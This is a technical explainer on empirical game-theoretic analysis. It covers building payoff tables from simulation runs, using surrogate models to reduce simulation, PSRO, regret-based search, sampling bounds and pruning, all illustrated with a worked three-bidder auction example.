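# Using machine learning to reduce simulation in the game-theoretic analysis of multiagent environments

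## Games defined by simulators and what it costs to solve them

Game theory studies situations in which what one participant gets depends on what the others do. An analyst needs a model of the game that specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff (a number that measures how good the outcome is) that every player gets from every combination of strategies. The analyst can write that model on a page for rock-paper-scissors or a textbook auction, but usually nobody can for a financial market or a company network with an intruder in it. Often, though, somebody can write a program that simulates the situation. The analyst runs the program with a strategy for each player and records what each player earned. The payoffs vary somewhat from run to run because the program includes random events.

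Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds a game model from simulation runs, then solves it for its equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This takes a great many runs. To reduce the number, researchers can train a machine learning model, called a surrogate, on the payoffs already simulated and use it to predict the others. Because surrogates make errors, an equilibrium computed from predicted payoffs may not hold in the simulator, where some player may have a better strategy. Reducing the number of runs is therefore of little use without some way to tell when to trust the equilibrium.

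### Three present-day examples

Regulators worry that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether that would still happen if each firm chose its algorithm rationally. In their simulator, two firms repeatedly set prices and sell to customers who respond to both prices. A strategy is a trained pricing agent together with a rule for how fast it adapts during play, and the main experiment has ten strategies. They simulated each pairing from 100 random starting prices, measured profits after 10,000 rounds, and did this for 40 separate draws of trained agents. That comes to 55 pairings (counting each strategy against itself), 220,000 games and about 2.2 billion pricing rounds for one setting of the firms' costs. When the firms had equal costs, profits in one equilibrium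 were about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When their costs were unequal, the collusion disappeared.

Simulating billions of rounds is practical when each agent is a small lookup table. When Luo and colleagues used language models as the firms, they measured payoffs after 50 rounds and cut the price grid from fifteen levels to four. They attribute the coarser grid, which changed the game they studied, to the cost of model access.

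In the second example, *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) also used language models as the players. They simulated phone calls between a scammer and a "baiter", a bot that poses as a victim to waste the scammer's time. Each side has ten tactics, such as urgency for the scammer and delay for the baiter. The value of urgency against delay depends on how the conversation has gone, so nobody can specify it in advance. They therefore simulated 300 phone calls, 100 for each of three language models, and set the value of each pair of tactics to the scammer's average score over all the turns in which that pair came up. This gave a ten-by-ten table for each model, which they solved for its equilibrium. Every turn took five language-model calls, so the 10,247 turns took about 51,000. The data are still thin, since GPT-4's 3,500 turns give an average of 35 observations per pair,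 with fewer for pairs that the models seldom chose.

In network defence, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, 2026) treat each trained controller as one strategy. An attacker's controller decides which machines to probe and compromise, and a defender's decides what to monitor and reset. To learn how well one controller does against another, they have to simulate the network many times with both.

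The method behind all three is about 25 years old. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) trace the idea of a game with a deliberately limited set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and colleagues. The earliest published game model they found that was estimated by simulation is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on agents bidding to form supply chains. Walsh then joined a group at IBM that studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Their 2002 paper was the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of simulated games. A few years later, at the University of Michigan, Wellman chose the word "empirical" for the name because the method relies on simulation, sampling and search, while most game theory at the time relied on deduction.

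### The payoff table, worked on a small auction

A pure strategy is one fixed way of playing, and a pure profile names one pure strategy for each player. A simulation query runs the simulator once on a chosen profile and returns a noisy payoff for each player. Averaging the results of many queries on the same profile gives an estimate of its expected payoffs. The payoff table lists the expected payoffs of every pure profile. In the true game, these are the simulator's exact expected payoffs, even if the simulator is an inaccurate model of the environment. An empirical game is a model whose payoffs come from a finite number of runs.

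Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. In each round the bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidders know how much they value the goods but not how much the others do. Working out optimal play would be hard, so the example has each bidder bid a fixed fraction of the value that the next good would add to what they have already won. The three strategies use the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

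Three players with three strategies each make 27 profiles. But the bidders are interchangeable. Game theorists call a game symmetric when all players have the same strategies and a player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice and on how many of the others chose each strategy. Then "two bidders at 0.3 and one at 0.5" is a single case, whoever the odd one out may be, and the 27 profiles shrink to ten. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. Their estimates, rearranged here so that each row fixes what the other two bidders do, are:

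| The other two bidders play | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If all three players bid at 0.3, the first row applies to each of them. Staying earns 51.5, moving to 0.5 earns 44.2, and moving to 0.7 earns 28.9, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only one. Bidding at 0.7 is the worst choice in every row, so no equilibrium contains it. Without 0.7, only the first, second and fourth rows can occur, and 0.3 beats 0.5 in all three.

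In the fourth row, however, 0.3 beats 0.5 by very little. If all three players bid at 0.5, each earns 36.8 and could get 36.9 by switching to 0.3. The most that any player could gain by changing strategy alone is called the regret of the profile, which here is 0.1. An epsilon-equilibrium is a profile whose regret is at most epsilon, so all-at-0.5 is a 0.1-equilibrium, even though each player earns about 15 less than in the exact equilibrium. Slightly noisier estimates could have put 36.8 and 36.9 in the opposite order and created a second equilibrium in the table. Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium that exists only in the estimated game spurious. In a test on 100 randomly drawn games, they found many spurious equilibria at 100 runs per profile, and steadily fewer as they raised the count to 1,000.

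Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, its support is the set of strategies that it plays with positive probability, and a mixed profile gives one mixed strategy to each player. In symbols, if $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s mixed strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, player $i$'s regret is

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s} u_i(s, \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

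where $s$ runs over that player's pure strategies, and the regret of the profile is the largest of these over all players. Work on two-player games often uses the word exploitability for the same quantity.

The term $u_i(s, \sigma_{-i})$ is a deviation payoff, which is what a player expects from one pure strategy while all the others follow a given mixture. To compute it from the table, we weight each row's payoff by the row's probability and add up the results. If each of the other two bidders tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.3 and 0.5, both bid 0.3 with probability 0.25, they split with probability 0.5, and both bid 0.5 with probability 0.25. The expected payoff of bidding 0.3 against them is then 0.25 × 51.5 + 0.5 × 44.7 + 0.25 × 36.9 = 44.45, and that of bidding 0.5 is 40.70. A bidder who tosses the same coin earns the average, about 42.58, so the regret when everyone tosses coins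 is about 1.88. Deviation payoffs are enough to check an equilibrium, because regret is the highest deviation payoff minus the payoff of the player's mixed strategy, which is itself a weighted average of the deviation payoffs of the strategies in its support.

This means that checking a candidate takes much less simulation than filling the table. To confirm the all-at-0.3 profile, an analyst needs that profile and the two with a single bidder at 0.5 or 0.7, which is three of the ten. In general, a pure profile has $\sum_i |S_i| - n$ neighbours that differ from it by one player's choice, where $|S_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s strategies and $n$ is the number of players. This count determines the size of a confirmation run, which is a batch of new simulations of a candidate equilibrium and the deviations from it. Mixed profiles take more simulation to confirm because the analyst has to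 cover every combination of strategies in the supports, but the number of combinations stays modest when the supports are small.

### How fast the table grows

Finding the candidate in the first place is the expensive part. Without symmetry, $n$ players with $m$ strategies each have $m^n$ profiles. With symmetry a profile is only a count of how many players chose each strategy, and the number of different counts is

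$$\binom{n+m-1}{n}.$$

For the auction that is $\binom{5}{3} = 10$. Some other sizes:

| Players | Strategies each | Profiles without symmetry | Profiles with symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 715 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 92,378 |

Symmetry greatly reduces the number of profiles, but the number is still exponential in the smaller of $n$ and $m$, so simulating every profile remains impractical for large games. Under role symmetry, players are interchangeable only within groups, such as buyers and sellers, and the number of profiles falls between the fully symmetric and asymmetric cases.

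Each profile then needs its own batch of runs. The auction above is quick enough to simulate that Wellman and colleagues could run it 10,000 times per profile. One run of a supply-chain trading game that they also describe took seven CPU-hours. At that rate, 10,000 runs for each of even the small auction's ten profiles would take 700,000 CPU-hours, or about eighty years on one processor.

An analyst who can't fill the table can either choose carefully which cells to simulate and reason with the incomplete table, or use a surrogate to generalise from the simulated cells to the rest.

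### A surrogate small enough to do by hand

Suppose the analyst wants to add a fourth bidding fraction, 0.4, to the auction. The number of different profiles doubles from ten to twenty, and simulating the ten new ones 10,000 times each would take 100,000 runs. But 0.4 lies halfway between 0.3 and 0.5, so a natural guess is that its payoffs do too. Against two bidders at 0.3, the fraction 0.3 earns 51.5 and the fraction 0.5 earns 44.2, so the guess for 0.4 is (51.5 + 44.2) / 2 = 47.85. This is linear interpolation, and like every larger surrogate, it uses simulated payoffs to make a prediction for a profile that nobody simulated.

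Wellman and colleagues then simulated the profile 10,000 times and got 50.48, so the guess was 2.63 too low. For the bidder who stays at 0.3 while one rival moves to 0.4, interpolation gives 48.1, which is 0.9 above the simulated 47.2.

When every bidder plays 0.3, each earns 51.5. The interpolated table predicts that a bidder who moves to 0.4 would earn 3.65 less, but in the simulator the bidder earns only 1.02 less. The move is unprofitable either way, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. However, the table overstates the loss from this deviation by a factor of more than three. If the simulated payoff from moving had been a little over 1 higher, the equilibrium would have failed and the interpolated table would not have shown it.

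The conclusion is correct, but the surrogate would have led to the old equilibrium whatever the simulator would have returned. An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger of them, so this surrogate can never predict that 0.4 beats both 0.3 and 0.5. The simulated payoffs in the top row, 51.5, 50.48 and 44.2, lie on a curve that bulges above the straight line, and such a curve can peak in the middle. In the fourth row, against two bidders at 0.5, interpolation puts 0.4 at 36.85, between 36.8 and 36.9. If that figure were too low by only 0.06, 0.4 would be the best reply.

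Average prediction error is a poor guide to whether an equilibrium survives, because that depends on where the errors fall and in which direction. The dangerous error is underestimating the payoff of a strategy that nobody plays at the equilibrium, since this can hide an incentive to deviate. In this example, one confirmation batch on the profile with one bidder at 0.4 and two at 0.3 is enough to determine whether all-at-0.3 survives the new strategy. That takes a tenth of the simulation needed for all ten new profiles. Analysts can also replace interpolation with richer models, such as neural networks, which can predict a payoff peak between the simulated points but may also predict one that doesn't exist.

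### PSRO and its payoff bill

In the auction a person chose the strategies. For games such as network defence the useful strategies are trained policies, and an analyst doesn't know beforehand which ones matter. Lanctot and colleagues gave the standard answer in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), with a procedure called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It grows each player's strategy pool, the set of strategies considered so far, in a loop:

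1. Start each player's pool with one or a few policies, often random ones.
2. Simulate every profile of the current pools that has no payoff yet, and so complete the payoff table.
3. Solve the table for a mixed profile, for instance a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) against opponents who draw their policies from that mixed profile. The result approximates a best response, the strategy that earns most against them.
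5. Add the new policies to the pools and go back to step 2. Stop when the new policies no longer earn more than the current solution.

When step 3 computes an exact equilibrium and step 4 computes exact best responses, this procedure is the double-oracle method, which McMahan and colleagues devised in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games (games where one side's gain is the other's loss). PSRO's innovation was to let the analyst use other solvers in step 3. Best responses to an exact equilibrium can overfit, meaning they do well against the few policies in its support and poorly against the rest. One solver that Lanctot and colleagues proposed therefore gives every policy in the opponents' mixture at least some minimum probability.

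The steps differ enormously in price. Solving the table takes milliseconds for a two-player game, according to Lanier and colleagues, and training a best response is a run of limited length. The cost of step 2 keeps rising, because each new policy has to meet everything already in the pools. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, work out by how much. When $N$ players' pools have just grown from $M-1$ to $M$ policies, and each profile needs $K$ runs, the new round costs

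$$\left(M^N - (M-1)^N\right) \times K$$

runs. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 runs per profile, that is (10,000 − 6,561) × 1,000, or about 3.44 million simulations for the latest round alone. The whole table up to that point has cost ten million. Liu and colleagues set against this about 10,000 simulations to train one best response. Four players need four of them, so in that round the payoff table costs about 86 times as much as all the training.

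The ratio of payoff-table simulation to training depends heavily on the assumptions. In experiments on Leduc poker (a toy version of poker with six cards) and the card game Goofspiel, Liu and colleagues report training each best response on 200,000 to 300,000 episodes. At 300,000 each, four best responses would take 1.2 million episodes, and the payoff table would take about three times as many. Symmetry would also reduce the simulation needed, since a symmetric four-player game adds only 220 new profiles in the tenth round instead of 3,439. With two players, the table grows only quadratically. The tenth round adds 19 profiles, which take 19,000 runs, about as many as training two best responses at 10,000 each. The table needs more simulation than training in later rounds, since the hundredth adds 199 profiles, and Liu and colleagues note that PSRO often runs for more than 100 rounds on Leduc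 poker.

Training can also be the slow part. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* notes that reinforcement learning may take a long time to reach a good response, and that each new policy may have to relearn basic behaviour. A surrogate for payoffs doesn't shorten this training. It helps when there are many profiles and runs are noisy or slow, as with several players, large pools or a detailed simulator. Some variants of PSRO avoid the payoff table and use the matches played during training instead.

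### Three gaps between the model and the world

Suppose an analyst has a payoff table and an equilibrium of it. Wellman and colleagues distinguish several ways the empirical game differs from the situation the analyst cares about, and three matter most here.

The simulator may not match the real world. Basta and colleagues use a language model to play a scammer, and a human criminal might hang up sooner. Luo and colleagues' simulated customers follow a standard demand formula, which real customers may not. Making a simulator faster can also make it less accurate. Lanier and colleagues point out that faster network simulators usually get their speed by leaving out detail about machines and traffic, and that detail may be the reason for simulating.

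An equilibrium may also fail to hold once strategies the analyst left out are considered. In the auction, the equilibrium is at 0.3, the lowest fraction in the table, so a bidder might do better still at 0.2. Adding strategies to a game cannot lower the regret of a fixed profile, since it only adds ways to deviate. The regret of the equilibria themselves need not fall steadily as the pool grows. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a two-player game with four strategies in which, if the analyst adds them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the successive equilibria have regret 3, 4, 5 and finally 0 in the full game. PSRO searches for omitted strategies that beat the current solution, and how well this works depends on how good the trained best responses are.

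The payoffs in the table are estimates, with sampling noise if the analyst simulated the profile and prediction error if a surrogate filled the cell. If no payoff is off by more than epsilon, an equilibrium of the estimated table has regret at most two epsilon in the true game. This bound depends on the largest error in the table, so one badly predicted cell is enough to make it useless.

Surrogates mainly affect the third gap. They replace sampling noise in a few cells with prediction error in many, and a confirmation run in the simulator can measure the resulting error. They also help indirectly with the second gap, because an analyst who needs less simulation for each new strategy can consider more of them. But a confirmation run over the same strategies can't reveal a strategy that nobody thought of, or a fault in the simulator, which the surrogate reproduces from its training data.

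## Choosing what to simulate without a learned model

Analysts had ways to avoid fully simulating the payoff table well before they used surrogates. Some methods choose each cell to simulate based on the results so far. Others start with the whole table and stop simulating a cell once further runs there can't change the answer. These methods avoid a surrogate's prediction errors, so a surrogate is worth using only if it saves much more simulation than they do.

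As in the auction, checking a pure profile requires simulating only that profile and its one-player deviations. In a two-player game with 21 strategies each, that means one row and one column, or 41 of the 441 cells. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, call a profile confirmed once the analyst has simulated it and all of these deviations. Until then, the largest gain from deviating found so far is only a lower bound on the profile's regret. The hard part is finding a profile worth checking in full.

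### Minimum-regret-first search

Jordan and colleagues first suppose that one query reveals a cell's exact payoffs. Their method for this case, minimum-regret-first search, always works on the profile that looks most stable so far:

1. Simulate a random profile and put it on a list with a lower bound of zero.
2. Take the profile with the smallest lower bound from the list.
3. If it is already confirmed, its lower bound is its regret. Record it, remove it from the list and go back to step 2.
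4. Otherwise, simulate one of its missing deviations, add the new profile to the list, and update the bounds of the new profile and its neighbours. Go back to step 2.

In step 4 the search has to predict which missing deviation is most likely to be profitable. It counts how often a move to each strategy has been profitable so far, and tries the strategy with the best record.

The three-bidder auction from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the search starts with everyone bidding 0.7, the worst strategy, and tries 0.5 as its first deviation.

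| Step | Profile simulated | Gain from switching that it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | none yet |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 7.9, from step 1's profile |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 9.4, from step 2's profile |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 11.2, from step 3's profile |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, from step 4's profile |
| 6 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.8, from step 5's profile |
| 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 7.3, from step 6's profile |
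| 8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 | none |

Step 5 confirms that all-at-0.5 has regret 0.1, with half of the ten profiles simulated, and an analyst who accepts that regret can stop there. Step 8 confirms the exact equilibrium, all-at-0.3, with two profiles still unsimulated.

Two profiles out of ten is a modest saving. To see what happens in larger games, Jordan and colleagues generated five-player games, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between −100 and 100. They compared minimum-regret-first search with an earlier tabu search by Sureka and Wurman, which moves from profile to profile by best responses and keeps a list of profiles it may not revisit. With ten strategies per player, there are 100,000 profiles, and confirming an equilibrium takes 46 of them. On average, minimum-regret-first search simulated 37% of the profiles before it confirmed an equilibrium, and the tabu search simulated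 42%. With five strategies per player, both needed a little over half of the 3,125 profiles. These averages cover only the games that had a pure equilibrium, which was 12 of the 20 at each size. Minimum-regret-first search confirmed profiles with low regret much earlier than the tabu search did.

The second test used congestion games, in which four players each choose a subset of four facilities and the payoff from a facility depends only on how many players use it. These games have 65,536 profiles, and confirming an equilibrium takes at least 61 of them. The tabu search needed about 66 profiles (0.10%), so it went almost straight to an equilibrium. Minimum-regret-first search needed about 98 (0.15%).

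Following best responses in a congestion game leads to an equilibrium, so a search that does this benefits even if the analyst doesn't know it is a congestion game. In the random games, the payoffs in one cell contain no information about those in any other, so the search has little structure to use.

### Where to spend noisy runs

Real simulators return noisy payoffs, and then an analyst has to decide how many runs each cell gets. Running minimum-regret-first search with, say, 30 runs per profile wastes runs on profiles that look hopeless after three. Jordan and colleagues' second method, information-gain search, reallocates the runs as the evidence comes in:

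1. For each payoff, keep a probability distribution for its true value, which narrows as runs accumulate.
2. From these, work out the distribution of every profile's regret, and from that the probability that the profile has the lowest regret in the game.
3. For each profile, estimate how far a few more runs there would shift these probabilities for its neighbours.
4. Simulate the profile with the largest expected shift and go back to step 1. At the end, return the profile that is most likely to have the lowest regret.

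The shift in step 3 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If more runs would move a profile's probability from $p$ to $q$, the shift is

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

and the search adds this up over the neighbours. The size of the change is what counts, whether it would strengthen the current favourite or overturn it. An older method, by Walsh and colleagues (2003), instead chose the runs that it expected to confirm the current candidate. Jordan and colleagues point out that this favours safe profiles, which are unlikely to change anybody's mind, so the search can get stuck on a poor candidate.

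The test game was a supply-chain trading game in which one run took nearly an hour. To avoid such long runs, the experiment treated previously estimated payoffs for five strategies and 35 profiles as the true game and added artificial noise. Each method got up to 1,000 samples, and its score was the true regret of the profile it returned, averaged over 100 repetitions. With noise at about the level of the real simulator (a standard deviation of 3.75 million, in the game's currency), information-gain search found better profiles than Walsh's method, and minimum-regret-first search with 30 runs per profile did worse than both at most sample sizes. With a standard deviation of 10 million, the 30-run search was about as good as information-gain search, and Walsh's method was the worst.

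That is a small test, and the method would be hard to scale up because every step recalculates a probability for each profile in the game. This is easy with 35 profiles but impractical with millions. As presented, both of Jordan and colleagues' methods also consider only pure profiles.

### Candidates that mix

For mixed equilibria, Wellman and colleagues describe a search over small sets of strategies. The analyst simulates every profile of strategies in a set, finds an equilibrium of that subgame, and simulates the deviations to strategies outside the set. If no deviation gains, the mixture is also an equilibrium of the whole game. If one does, the analyst adds that strategy to the set, simulates the missing profiles, and solves the larger subgame.

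In the symmetric game with ten players and ten strategies, confirming that a mixture over two strategies is an equilibrium requires simulating only 91 of the 92,378 profiles. These are the 11 in which everyone plays one of those two strategies, plus 10 for each of the eight outside strategies. The search may go through many candidates before one survives, and it can also run out of candidates without finding an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues give a three-player example with strategies A, B and C in which the analyst has simulated everything except the profile with one player on each. Every smaller subgame has an equilibrium that a strategy outside it beats, in a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, and the true equilibrium mixes all three strategies and depends on the missing profile. In the worst case, the search simulates every profile.

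Even for a fixed candidate, confirmation can take fewer simulation runs, because some deviations need fewer than others. *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, by Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues, treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler learns about several slot machines by playing them and decides which to play next. Here the machines are the possible deviations, and the goal is to bound the largest gain from deviating. Similar methods exist for ranking agents.

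### The price of a guarantee for the whole table

Another approach is to estimate every cell so accurately that the bound from the previous section, twice the largest payoff error, is small enough to be useful. The proof of the bound is short. Suppose that no estimated payoff $\hat u_i$ differs from the true payoff $u_i$ by more than $\tau$, for any player or pure profile. Let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium of the estimated game. Then for any player $i$ and any pure strategy $s$ that the player might switch to,

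$$u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(s,\sigma_{-i}) + \tau \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + \tau \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2\tau.$$

The first and last steps hold because the payoff of a mixed profile is a weighted average of cells, so its error is at most the largest cell error. The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can gain by switching there. The regret of $\sigma$ in the true game is therefore at most $2\tau$. If the solver instead returns a profile with regret $\gamma$ in the estimated game, the bound becomes $2\tau + \gamma$. By the same argument in reverse, every true equilibrium has regret at most $2\tau$ in the estimated game, so an analyst who wants all the true equilibria can find them among the estimated game's $2\tau$-equilibria. Any false ones in that set have true regret of at most $4\tau$.

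Two errors in opposite directions are enough to reach the limit. Suppose the true payoffs are 0.50 from staying and 0.60 from switching, but both are estimated at 0.55, so each estimate is off by 0.05. In the estimated game, switching gains nothing, but the true regret from staying is 0.10.

How many runs does $\tau = 0.05$ take in the 21 by 21 game, with payoffs between 0 and 1? Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of $m$ independent runs is off by more than $\tau$ to $2e^{-2m\tau^2}$. The game has 882 payoffs, two for each of its 441 cells, and the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most 882 times as large. (This step is the union bound.) To keep the total below 5%, we need

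$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2 \times 882 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 2{,}095$$

runs per cell, or about 924,000 in all. That guarantees a regret of at most 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range, with 95% confidence. Halving the error would quadruple the bill. The number of cells matters much less to the runs *per cell*, since it enters only through the logarithm, and estimating a single cell this accurately would already take 877 runs.

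If an analyst already has a pure candidate, only 42 payoffs matter, the 21 that each player could get against the other's strategy. The same formula gives 1,486 runs for each of 41 cells, or about 61,000 in total, to estimate the candidate's regret to within 0.1. That is a fifteenth of the runs needed for the full table. The runs have to be new, because a candidate chosen from a noisy table probably looked good partly because of lucky runs. So a surrogate that supplies a good candidate doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. Lanier and colleagues have proved a sharper bound that weights errors by equilibrium play.

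The total of 924,000 runs is also based on the worst case for noise, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the payoffs. Bennett's inequality also uses their variance. If the standard deviation is known to be at most 0.1, the version in Wellman and colleagues' survey requires only 224 runs per cell, or about 99,000 in total. If the variance is unknown, the analyst can estimate it from the same runs, but will need somewhat more of them.

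### Stopping early on cells that no longer matter

Progressive sampling runs the simulator in batches and checks after each batch which payoffs need no more runs. *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald, 2020) combines it with pruning, which drops those payoffs from later batches. Each run returns the payoffs of all players, so a cell can be skipped only when no player's payoff in it needs more runs.

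Checking repeatedly increases the number of runs needed for a payoff that is never dropped early, because the error bars have to hold at every check. With ten batches in the 21 by 21 game, such a payoff needs 2,555 runs instead of 2,095. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) shows that a good schedule limits the worst-case increase to a factor that grows extremely slowly (as the logarithm of a logarithm) with the accuracy required.

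Well-estimated pruning, one of two main pruning methods, stops sampling a payoff once its error bar is within the target $\tau$. This helps when some cells are noisier than others, because the less noisy cells need fewer samples. Every error stays below $\tau$, so the $2\tau$ guarantee still holds for both pure and mixed equilibria.

Regret pruning stops simulating a player's payoff in a cell once the player would certainly do better by switching strategies. Suppose every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, and a player earns an estimated 0.30 in some cell and 0.55 after switching. The true payoffs are then at most 0.40 and at least 0.45, respectively, so switching gains at least 0.05. The cell can't be a pure equilibrium, and the player's payoff there doesn't need a more precise estimate. For mixed equilibria, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues used a more cautious rule that drops a strategy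 only when another one clearly beats it against everything the opponents might sensibly play.

They tested the cautious rule on generated games with payoffs between −10 and 10. The table shows results for zero-sum games with a target error of 0.125, using Hoeffding's inequality to compute the error bars. "Uniform" means sampling every payoff the same number of times.

| Strategies per player | Samples, uniform | Samples, with pruning | Change |
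|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 540,000 | 940,000 | +74% |
| 10 | 2.54 million | 2.68 million | +6% |
| 20 | 11.71 million | 8.29 million | −29% |
| 30 | 28.41 million | 16.91 million | −40% |

Pruning increased the number of samples needed in small games. Its four batches took a quarter, a half, one and two times the uniform number of samples, so a payoff that was never pruned took 3.75 times as many samples as under uniform sampling. The estimates of these payoffs were more accurate than the target, with errors of 0.08 or 0.09. In larger games, pruning dropped enough payoffs to make up for the extra samples. It saved nothing in Grab the Dollar, where two players decide when to grab a prize, because many cells have identical payoffs and few strategies are clearly worse than others.

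Areyan Viqueira and colleagues claimed that, under the original regret rule, even approximate pure equilibria of the pruned table would be approximate equilibria of the true game. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample in which only one player has a real choice, between strategies truly worth 2 and 1, and the target error is 0.2. The rule drops the second strategy early, when its estimate is 1.45. After later batches, the first strategy's estimate is 1.8, so the second's estimated regret is only 0.35. That is within the allowance of 0.4 for an approximate equilibrium, but the second strategy's true regret is 1, above the promised limit of 0.8. The claim still holds for exact pure equilibria of the table, but many games have no pure equilibrium, and in others nobody can compute one in reasonable time.

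Mishra and colleagues fixed this by delaying the pruning. The analyst sets a tolerance for approximate pure equilibria in advance, and the rule drops a payoff only if its cell can't be mistaken for an equilibrium within that tolerance. They also proposed a stricter rule for mixed equilibria, which drops a payoff once the regret there certainly exceeds the target error plus the payoff's own remaining error. According to their theorem, any exact equilibrium of the resulting table, pure or mixed, has true regret of at most twice the target error.

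The theorem does not hold in general for mixed equilibria. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Take a target error of 0.05, and suppose that after an early batch every estimate is within 0.45 of the truth. The row player clearly regrets the two mismatches, so the rule stops refining the estimates of those payoffs, which could be left at −0.6 (heads against tails) and −1.4 (tails against heads) when both should be −1. Even if later batches get everything else exactly right, the column player shows heads 40% of the time in the estimated game's equilibrium, when it should be 50%. The row player can then gain 0.2 by always showing tails, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.1. Errors in the dropped payoffs matter here because a mixed equilibrium puts weight on cells that one player or the other regrets.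 Someone who wants mixed equilibria can rely on well-estimated pruning alone, or use the faster rule to get a candidate and then confirm it.

Mishra and colleagues compared their rules with well-estimated pruning alone on random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player. At the smallest target errors, down to a hundredth of the payoff range, the rule for pure equilibria used over 50% fewer queries and the stricter rule over 40% fewer. The 2020 rule used more queries than the baseline because it gave every payoff the same error bar, even those with little noise. Random zero-sum games of this size almost never have a pure equilibrium, so the saving of over 50% comes from games where the guarantee for pure equilibria is of little use except for rough approximations.

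These methods save only a fraction of a very large number of simulations. In 2026, Lanier and colleagues compared a surrogate with the methods in this section at small simulation budgets, and progressive sampling couldn't prune any profiles.

### How few cells can be enough

*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues, 2013) studies whether a better search could find an equilibrium in any game from only a few cells of the payoff table. It assumes that each query reveals exact payoffs and analyzes the worst case, meaning the smallest number of queries with which some algorithm can solve every game of a given type.

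Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with $k$ strategies each can require simulating all $k^2$ cells. The argument uses a larger version of matching pennies, in which the column player pays 1 if both players choose the same strategy and receives 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise evenly over all their strategies. If we change every payoff by a tiny amount, the equilibrium still uses every strategy, but its exact probabilities depend on every cell, so with 21 strategies each, knowing 440 of the 441 cells isn't enough.

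Approximate equilibria can take far fewer queries to find. With payoffs between 0 and 1, $2k-1$ queries are always enough for a regret of at most 0.5. The method queries any one row and finds the column player's best reply to it, then queries that column and finds the row player's best reply. The column player plays its reply, and the row player plays the first row and its own best reply with probability 1/2 each. The row player's regret is at most 0.5 because it plays a best reply half the time. The column player's regret is at most 0.5 because its column is a best reply to the first row, which is played half the time. For $k=21$ this takes 41 queries, the same number as a confirmation run, which also queries one row and one column. However, a regret of half the payoff range is close to useless in practice.

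Much less is known about allowed regrets between 0 and 0.5. Fearnley and colleagues proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $k \log k$ if the allowed regret shrinks like $1/\log k$. Fearnley and Savani later found a randomised algorithm that achieves a regret of about 0.38 using on the order of $k \log k$ queries.

Yakov Babichenko proved in 2013 that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of players, even when each has only a few strategies. His result is for well-supported approximate equilibria, in which every strategy a player uses must have an expected payoff within $10^{-8}$ of a best response's. An ordinary epsilon-equilibrium restricts only a player's average payoff, and Fearnley and colleagues described that case as still open when they wrote.

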